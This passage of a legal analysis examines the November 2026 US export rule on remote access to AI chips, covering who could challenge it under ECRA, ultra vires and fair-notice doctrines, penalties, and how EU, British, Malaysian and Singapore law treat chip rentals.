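Section 4813 tells the Commerce Secretary to carry out ECRA "on behalf of the President" and "in consultation with" the heads of other departments. Letting the Treasury and the National Security Council write the rule goes beyond consultation. But section 4814 requires the President to rely on several named officials "and the heads of other Federal agencies as appropriate", partly to benefit from their experience. The Treasury Secretary is not named but could be one of the other agency heads.

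The Treasury has no authority to give Commerce orders, but the National Security Council works for the President, who does. A court would also normally treat a rule that Commerce published in its own regulations as Commerce's decision, so the rule's unusual authorship is unlikely to invalidate it.

The White House's involvement could still lead a court to give BIS less respect on questions that Congress left to the Secretary's judgment, such as whether 12,000,000 is a sensible threshold. But justices who want to give the President flexibility in foreign affairs might count that involvement in the rule's favor.

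## Who can challenge the rule in court, and on what grounds

A rule with weak legal support can stay in force for years if no court can examine it closely. Courts normally review federal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which also requires most agencies to publish a draft rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect. Congress exempted "the functions exercised" under ECRA from nearly all of the APA (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Companies can still challenge the remote access rule, but on narrower grounds or at greater risk.

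### What the exemption takes away

Because of the exemption, BIS could put the rule into force the day it was published and ask for comments afterward. Section 4821 still required the President to notify one committee in each house of Congress in advance and explain the reasons for the change.

The loss of ordinary court review matters more. If the APA applied, a data center could ask a judge to set aside the rule because BIS misread ECRA, poorly explained its change of position or chose the figure of 12,000,000 without evidence. *Loper Bright* would help with the first argument, but the Supreme Court based that decision largely on the APA's instructions to reviewing courts, which section 4821 also excludes. A challenger can still cite the older principle, which the Court also invoked, that judges decide what the law means.

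Congress had put a similar exemption in the earlier export statute. A National Academies study published while that statute was in force criticized it for beginning "by depriving exporters of any review of adverse agency action". The study argued that courts could safely hear more of these cases if they did not decide political questions.

Unlike ECRA, IEEPA does not exempt the government's actions from review under the APA. The Tornado Cash users who defeated the Treasury sued under the APA. So did the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, which in 2021 persuaded a trial judge to block a Defense Department blacklisting made under a different statute, partly because the evidence was thin. By using ECRA, the government gave up IEEPA's broader wording but gained much better protection from lawsuits.

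### The test for acting wholly outside the law

Courts may still hear a claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond its powers". Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, explained what such a claim requires when he rejected the textile company's attempt to get off the Entity List. The company had to show that:

1. "the statutory preclusion of review is implied rather than express";
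2. "there is no alternative procedure for review of the statutory claim";
3. the agency "plainly acts in excess of its delegated powers" and violates a specific prohibition in the statute "that is clear and mandatory".

ECRA's express exemption covers only the APA, so it does not rule out every challenge. The court therefore considered whether Commerce had violated a clear prohibition. Katsas wrote that the error must be "so extreme that one may view it as jurisdictional or nearly so". Eleven days earlier, the same court had used this standard to reject FedEx's challenge to BIS's view that a carrier can be liable for helping an illegal export without knowing of the violation.

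The leading example of a successful claim is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had said that the National Labor Relations Board "shall not" put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The Board created a mixed unit without holding a vote. The Supreme Court let the professionals' union sue because the Board had done something Congress had expressly prohibited.

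The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that ultra vires claims rarely succeed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in Texas, away from any reactor. Texas and a company called Fasken argued that the Commission's power to license storage did not cover private sites like this one. The Court replied that they had tried to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument as an ultra vires claim". It said ultra vires review applies only when an agency acts entirely "in excess of its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. Texas and Fasken also had another route to court, through the Commission's own proceedings. Farah (2025) reported in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that at least two legal experts expected the decision to limit ultra vires claims against other agencies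 too.

### Why missing authority is not enough

An argument that BIS lacks clear authority over rentals does not meet this test, because an unclear statute contains no clear prohibition. It resembles the argument in the nuclear case, that an agency's admitted power does not extend as far as the agency claimed. Unclear wording counts against the agency under the major questions doctrine, but it protects the agency in *ultra vires* review.

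A judge could conclude that BIS misread "a change in the end-use" and still dismiss the case, because Congress limited what counts as an in-country transfer but did not prohibit the Secretary from regulating remote access. The challenge would have a better chance against the duty on data centers that already had Chinese customers, since continuing to rent to them is hard to call a "change".

BIS would answer by citing ECRA's catch-all, paragraph (16) of section 4813(a), which Katsas read broadly. He reasoned that blacklisting human rights abusers helps to "carry out" the statute because protecting human rights is one of the goals in its policy statement, and that the listing was not "otherwise prohibited by law" because Congress had said nothing against it. The same reasoning would support almost any measure against a foreign military's access to chips. But the court applied a standard very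 favorable to the government and deferred further because the case involved foreign affairs. Without that standard and extra deference, another court might read paragraph (16) more narrowly.

The court also gave no weight to a bill that would have added human rights abuses to the grounds for listing a company. Changji argued that Congress would not need the bill if Commerce already had that power. Katsas answered that the bill would still be useful because it would settle the dispute. BIS can make the same argument about the Remote Access Security Act.

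Courts reject other objections without considering their merits. The D.C. Circuit refused to check the evidence that Changji used forced labor, so it would not examine whether 12,000,000 is a sensible threshold. It also doubted that *ultra vires* review covers an agency's breach of its own regulations. A data center that thinks BIS has misread the 2023 control would therefore probably have to wait until BIS tried to punish it before challenging that reading in court.

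ECRA contains at least one prohibition of the kind the test requires, the rule that "no fee may be charged" for a license application. A company that had to give the government a share of its sales to get a license could cite that rule. But the companies that agreed to such terms in 2025 wanted to win back a market and had little reason to challenge the arrangement in court.

An *ultra vires* suit must begin in a federal trial court. An American company could usually file near its headquarters, where the local appeals court is bound by Supreme Court decisions but not by the D.C. Circuit's. Winning would probably help only the company that sued, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that trial judges generally may not block a government policy for people outside the lawsuit. The Court left open whether they can cancel a whole rule under the APA, but that part of the APA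 does not apply to actions under ECRA.

### Constitutional claims

Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court said that it would not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress made that intent clear. A company can therefore argue that BIS denied it due process or that Congress delegated too much power to BIS, though few Justices are likely to agree with the delegation argument.

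The main obstacle to challenging the rule is that foreign companies own most of the data centers it affects. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the U.S. Constitution. A Malaysian company with no business in the United States would therefore struggle to bring a due process claim.

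An American server dealer or the American subsidiary of a Chinese group could bring a due process claim. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had to show a Chinese-owned American company the unclassified evidence against it before making it sell its wind farms near a Navy site. That holding would help a company that receives an individual letter from BIS imposing a license requirement, but not one challenging section 744.24 itself, because the Constitution does not entitle people to individual hearings before an agency makes a general rule.

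### Defending against a fine or a prosecution

A company can also ignore the disputed requirement and argue against it if the government brings a case. It can face a civil fine even if it didn't intend to break the rule. The fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, but nobody has settled what that value would be for a rental. If the value is the price of the thousand H100s in Malaysia, at about $30,000 each, the maximum fine is $60 million. If it is the rent for three months, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the maximum is about $8.6 million.

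BIS can impose a fine only after offering a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints or borrows from another agency. Such a judge is unlikely to declare a Commerce regulation invalid. 50 U.S.C. § 4819 requires the hearing to follow the APA's hearing rules but does not restore the APA's chapter on court review. A company that loses may therefore face the *ultra vires* standard again in court.

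BIS can ban a company from exporting or transferring controlled items, which may be a greater danger than a fine. Congress does not require a hearing before BIS issues a temporary denial order to prevent an imminent violation. A data center that cannot get new chips or repairs may go out of business before any court hears its arguments. Most companies settle their cases with BIS, as Bosch and Applied Materials did, so judges rarely interpret export regulations.

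A challenger has the best legal arguments as a defendant in a criminal trial. The government must prove its case to a jury, and the Supreme Court said in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that criminal laws "are for courts, not for the Government, to construe". The defendant can argue that a rental is not an in-country transfer, without showing an extreme error by BIS. Two decisions under the earlier export statute suggest the limits of such challenges. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), the Ninth Circuit did not let defendants contest the reasons for putting their goods on the control list. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), it accepted that courts could hear claims that the Secretary had exceeded his authority.

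If ECRA remains unclear after a court has used the ordinary methods of interpretation, a defendant can invoke the rule of lenity, under which judges traditionally read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Lenity is less useful in an early challenge to the whole regulation. In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), the Supreme Court said it had never made lenity the standard for such challenges merely because a statute carried criminal penalties.

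The government must also prove willfulness, which generally means that the defendant knew its conduct was unlawful. A provider that had read BIS's advisory opinions and rented out its chips openly would have a strong defense on this point for its conduct before November 2026. A provider that continued afterward because its lawyers thought the rule invalid would be taking a much greater risk. A convicted company can also lose the property it used in the offense.

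### Fair notice and the advisory opinions

Due process forbids the government to punish people for breaking a rule that they could not reasonably have understood. The Supreme Court applied this principle in the second *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* decision (2012). The FCC had traditionally been lenient toward brief swearing and nudity on television, but in 2004 it announced a stricter policy and applied it to earlier broadcasts. It fined ABC stations about $1.24 million for a 2003 scene that showed a woman's bare buttocks for seven seconds. The Court set aside the findings against the broadcasters without deciding whether the new policy was lawful. The FCC argued that a 1960 decision had warned broadcasters about nudity, but the Court thought an isolated and ambiguous statement was not enough notice.

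The D.C. Circuit had already applied the principle to technical regulations in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). General Electric had distilled a solvent used in disposing of toxic chemicals, and the EPA fined it under an unclear regulation. The court accepted the EPA's reading but canceled the fine. It asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the required standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements.

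If BIS tried to fine the Malaysian company for renting all its chips in 2025 to the company in Shenzhen, it would rely on its recent claim that the 2023 control had always covered a data center's main remote user. But the National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention delivering computing power as a service, and BIS had not withdrawn its published letters saying that this was outside the EAR.

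BIS also weakened its own case in November 2026, when it wrote in the summary of its remote access rule that it was establishing "new restrictions" on supplying computing power from abroad. In its press release, BIS attributed the rule to an "evolving technological landscape". Representative Lawler told the House that the existing controls did not apply to remote access. His statement does not determine what the regulations mean, but a Malaysian company could hardly have been expected to understand them better than he did.

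BIS's best evidence of notice is its May 2025 policy statement on AI training. Because the statement covered models for weapons and military intelligence, it would be strong evidence against a provider that knew its customer was building such models, but would barely count against one serving a retailer. BIS could also argue that the 2009 letter answered one company's questions about different facts. That would defeat a claim that the letter bound BIS, but it would not settle fair notice, which depends on what a careful reader would have understood. On these facts, a fine for the 2025 rental should fail even if a court accepts BIS's reading of the 2023 control.

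The defense would not protect a company that bought chips as a front for a Chinese firm, because the phrase "for an entity" gives reasonable warning about that arrangement. It also does not protect future conduct, because since 19 November 2026 providers have known what BIS thinks. A company that began renting in 2025 and continued into December 2026 would have a strong defense for its conduct before that date but a poor one afterward.

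A foreign provider that BIS charges might still be able to argue that it lacked fair notice without proving that it has constitutional rights. In *Satellite Broadcasting v. FCC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit treated notice as part of administrative law as well as due process. The provider could also argue that BIS made law retroactively. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot write a retroactive regulation unless Congress expressly allows it, and ECRA does not. BIS can avoid *Bowen* only if it was explaining what the 2023 control already meant, because a change to the control cannot apply to earlier rentals.

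### Who could sue, and who would want to

A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Data centers with large Chinese customers can do this easily. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer emphasizes that the rule has no "grandfather" clause for arrangements that predate it. A Chinese customer that loses its computing power is injured too, and foreign companies may sue in American courts, as Changji did.

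Chip makers and dealers can point to their own compliance costs and lost sales as injuries. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge car emission standards because the standards would reduce fuel sales. People who think the rule is too weak would have much more trouble. A senator or campaign group that objects to the exemption for recommender systems has no injury beyond disagreement with the policy.

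The companies with the strongest grounds to sue often have the most to lose by suing, because they will keep needing export licenses, which BIS decides on case by case. The APA exemption also covers those decisions, so a company that suspected retaliation would find it hard to prove or challenge. Nvidia lobbied against the remote access rule before it came out, and can expect more from further lobbying than from a lawsuit that is unlikely to succeed.

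To show that the rule injures it, a data center company would probably have to state publicly how much computing power it rents to Chinese customers. If one of those customers took more than half of its capacity after November 2023, the statement would help BIS make a case against the company. A lawsuit would also probably take longer than the 90 days existing providers have to get a license, unless a judge granted an emergency order. Many providers will find it cheaper to drop the customer or reduce the rental below the threshold than to sue.

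The most likely plaintiffs are companies with little left to lose, such as a provider that depends on Chinese customers and whose license application BIS has refused, or a company already on the Entity List. A trade association could also sue on its members' behalf so that they don't have to appear as plaintiffs, though a court might still want evidence that at least one member was injured.

Nobody appears to have sued over the rule by early December 2026. Companies can still send BIS their objections as comments until 19 January 2027, but that will not strengthen a later lawsuit. Agencies subject to the APA must respond to significant objections, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignores them. BIS has no such duty under ECRA, so a company cannot win a case by arguing that BIS failed to answer its objections.

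## How the question is answered in the European Union, Britain, Malaysia and Singapore

Data centers in the European Union, Britain, Malaysia and Singapore must also obey local law, but none of these places has a rule like the American one. Their export laws mainly cover goods that leave the territory and know-how that reaches someone abroad, and renting out a chip in a local data center is neither. Their governments have some power over services and suspicious customers, but how much varies considerably.

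### The European Union

The European Union's main export control law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which applies directly in all 27 member states. National authorities issue the licenses, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, updates a common list of controlled items.

Export includes sending software or technology abroad electronically and "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU. That wording covers only software and technology. If a company in Frankfurt rents a thousand H100s to the company in Shenzhen, the customer is paying for remote use of hardware. The regulation also has no equivalent of the in-country transfer on which BIS relies. If a European machine ends up in Malaysia and its owner puts it to a new use there, EU law does not treat that as another export.

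The position on software is less clear. *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)*, a leaflet from Germany's export office, BAFA, mentions renting computing power, but its licensing test is whether listed technology or software becomes accessible from outside the EU. BAFA thinks that letting a foreign customer use listed software on a server is an export even if the customer cannot download it, because someone who can use software at any time is in practice as well off as someone who possesses it. BIS took the opposite view in its 2014 opinion on online storefronts. Under BAFA's view, the Frankfurt company might need a German license if it supplied listed software along with its chips, unless the software only encrypted the connection. BAFA's reasoning would also fit a rented chip quite well, but the regulation's wording does not, and the leaflet is not legally binding.

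The technology industry wants the EU to adopt the American approach of 2014. DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) argues that access to a hosted service is not an export if the user never reaches the underlying code. AmCham EU's *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025) repeats a request for guidance that the group first made in 2021. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that national experts discussed electronic transfers in 2024, but the guidelines it lists concern surveillance products and data collection. The Commission is now evaluating the whole Dual-Use Regulation, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*.

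The controls on technical assistance come closer to covering a rental. They apply to an EU company working in another country, such as a German operator of a data center in Malaysia, and they define technical assistance to include "any other technical service". But the definition's examples, such as instruction, advice and training, all involve passing on skill or knowledge, so it is doubtful whether renting out a machine counts.

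Even if it does, the provider needs a license only when the authorities have told it that the listed items involved may serve one of three purposes: weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported military goods. A provider that already knows of such a purpose must report it to the authorities, who decide whether to require a license. The military clause may not apply to China, because it covers only embargoes imposed by a formal decision of the EU's Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council, and European leaders announced their 1989 embargo on China in a political declaration.

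Member states can add to these controls by requiring a license for unlisted goods when an exporter merely has grounds to suspect one of the three purposes. Sixteen of the 27 have done so, Belgium only in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. Member states may also restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, but this power covers only exports.

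Germany has a broader power. Under section 6 of its Foreign Trade Act, the economy ministry can restrict a particular foreign transaction to avert a danger to the country's essential security interests, among other things. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. The ministry used this power in April 2022 to put Gazprom's German subsidiary under a trustee. The ministry could probably use it to stop a rental to a Chinese military laboratory, but a general ban on renting to Chinese companies would go well beyond a single case.

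EU law recognizes only narrow implied powers. In *Germany v Commission* (1987), the Court of Justice held that when a treaty gives the Commission a specific task, it also gives the powers indispensable to that task. The Commission had to promote cooperation on social policy, so it could require governments to report their plans for workers from outside the EU, but it could not dictate what the plans said. Under the export regulation, the Commission mostly issues guidance and updates lists, which must follow commitments made in international export control groups. An implied power might let the Commission ask governments about chip rentals, but it would not let the Commission forbid them.

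The EU's lawmakers could restrict access to cloud computing, because the treaties give them power over trade in services. The EU already restricts computing services through its sanctions on Russia. In October 2025 the Council, which represents the member governments, barred EU companies from providing AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. The sanctions also forbid people to knowingly and intentionally take part in getting around them, a prohibition that the export regulation lacks.

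### Britain

Britain controls exports under the Export Control Act 2002 and orders that ministers make under it, chiefly the Export Control Order 2008. Northern Ireland also applies the EU regulation. According to the official *Guidance on transfer abroad of controlled military technology*, before the act a company needed a license to post military designs abroad but not to email them. The act let ministers control transfers of technology by any means, and they used this power to close the gap.

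Under the British government's guidance on cloud services, *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), the need for a license depends on where people are, not where the servers are. A British company can store controlled designs on a server in another country without a license if only people in Britain open them. It needs a license before an engineer in Shenzhen opens the same files, even if the server is in London. But the guidance concerns controlled technology, which someone who rents an H100 does not receive. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a case study in the guidance does not count software as a service as an export, so Britain and Germany seem to disagree about hosted software.

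The 2002 act lets ministers control technical assistance, which it defines broadly enough to include services connected with the use of goods. That could plausibly include renting a chip to a customer abroad. So far, ministers have used this power mainly to restrict help with weapons of mass destruction. The government also added China to its military end-use controls in 2022, but those apply to exports and transfers. To cover ordinary rentals, ministers would have to make a new order, probably on national security grounds, and defend their reading of "technical assistance" in court.

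British courts also allow a public body to do what is reasonably incidental to its express powers. The House of Lords, then the highest court, adopted this principle in *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880). It showed the principle's limits in *McCarthy & Stone v Richmond* (1991), where a council had charged developers £25 for advice before they applied for planning permission. The Lords held that giving advice was incidental to deciding applications, but that charging for it was "incidental to the incidental" and therefore unlawful.

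By the same reasoning, export officials could ask a license applicant about its cloud customers, because the answers help them decide the application. Requiring a license for the rental itself would create a new restriction with criminal penalties, and British courts expect clear statutory words for that. They are also strict about government charges. In *Attorney General v Wilts United Dairies* (1922), the House of Lords struck down a charge of twopence a gallon that the government had demanded for licenses to buy milk. A British minister who asked for a share of chip sales in return for a license would face that precedent, even without an express ban on fees like the one in ECRA.

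### Malaysia

Malaysia's export law is the Strategic Trade Act 2010. According to the government's notice to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), the act controls the export, transshipment, transit and brokering of strategic items, and activities that may help someone build or deliver weapons of mass destruction. Renting out a chip that stays in Malaysia falls outside these controls unless the customer is working on such weapons.

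In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting powerful American AI chips would require a permit. The ministry treats the chips as "unlisted" items rather than adding them to its list of strategic items. The Strategic Trade Act covers unlisted items if they may be used in a restricted activity.

Malaysia's permit rule raises a question of authority much like the American one. The ministry's public statement described a permit requirement for every shipment. But the investment bank MIDF, quoted by TechNode Global, read the ministry's directive to exporters as requiring a permit only after an exporter had given 30 days' notice that it knew or suspected a restricted use. MIDF's narrower reading fits a catch-all clause better. If it is right, a trader who ships H100s to a Chinese retailer and has no reason to suspect a weapons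 program may not need a permit.

On 12 November 2026, reporters asked Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. He replied that if the company had bought chips for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that six days later he told data centers to comply with the new American rule, and that by then Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. His instruction appears to have no basis in Malaysian statute. The ministry had not issued a formal notice by late November because it was still asking Washington what the rule meant.

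Malaysia's government wants a law requiring data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. The disclosures would cover only chips under American export controls, and the government expects to put a data center bill before Parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The ministry has no details yet about operators' customers in China, and an analyst told the newspaper that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of buyers and told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

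Electricity figures would be a rough check at best. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and of a B200 as 1,000 watts. A thousand H100s or 700 B200s would therefore draw up to 700 kilowatts, before counting cooling and other equipment, but the H100s would have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million and the B200s 25.2 million. Neither power draw nor TPP identifies who is using the chips.

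The plan mainly targets companies that import chips and then smuggle them out. Nothing announced so far would forbid a Malaysian company from renting chips to a Chinese one. For now, the restriction on such rentals comes from the United States, which also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and Singapore.

### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers goods that leave or pass through the country, electronic transfers of technology, and brokering. Its catch-all provision covers unlisted goods and technology only where they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The Act therefore does not cover a Singapore company that rents out chips to a Chinese retailer if the chips stay in Singapore. The government has said that it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies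 to take them into account.

Many chips sold through Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, but a minister told Parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* (2026).

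Prosecutors have relied on fraud law in Singapore's main case about diverted servers. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allege, executives of the Aperia group told the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went on to Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* lists charges of fraud, money laundering and fraudulent trading, and mentions none under the strategic goods law.

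In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of acquiring the proceeds of crime. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two companies he helped run had bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million, and that the next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

Fraud law prohibits lying to a supplier, but not renting out the servers. Prosecutors say that another defendant falsely told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them to others. A true statement would not have been fraud, even if some of those customers were Chinese. The American rule of November 2026 could make such cases more common, because sellers now have to ask data centers about their customers. An operator that hides a large Chinese customer to get chips may be deceiving its supplier, and could then face fraud charges in Singapore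 even though Singapore's export law does not restrict the rental.

### Express words, catch-all clauses and implied powers

| Jurisdiction | Closest legal basis for acting against a rental | Kind of authority | Official position on renting out bare chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Technical assistance controls, plus national powers such as Germany's section 6 | Catch-all clauses | None from the Commission. BAFA's test depends on access to listed software or technology |
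| Britain | Ministers' power to control technical assistance by order | Express words, which ministers have used mainly for weapons of mass destruction | None found |
| Malaysia | Control of activities that may help weapons programs | Catch-all clause | The trade minister saw no law against buying chips for a company's own data center |
| Singapore | Fraud law, if the operator lied to its supplier | Express words about deception | None found |
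| United States | Change of end use as an in-country transfer | Disputed reading of express words, with implied power as a fallback | Large rentals to restricted-country companies need a license |

None of the four governments outside the United States has claimed an implied power to control rentals. Legal tradition is only part of the reason. Malaysia and Singapore both have interpretation statutes under which a power to do something includes the powers reasonably necessary to do it, which is close to the British rule. But an implied power has to support an express one, and these governments mostly control what crosses their own borders. Renting a chip in a Johor data center to a Chinese company does not defeat a Malaysian permit rule meant to stop the chip from leaving, but it may well defeat the American ban on supplying Chinese companies. BIS therefore has a reason to claim a power over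 rentals that Malaysia's trade ministry does not.

No court in any of the four jurisdictions appears to have decided whether renting out a chip is an export, a transfer of technology or technical assistance. The most important open questions are whether "any other technical service" in the EU regulation includes computing power, and whether the British power over technical assistance covers it. If either does, the authorities there would have a firmer textual basis than BIS has, though existing EU controls would still apply only to customers linked to weapons or certain military uses.
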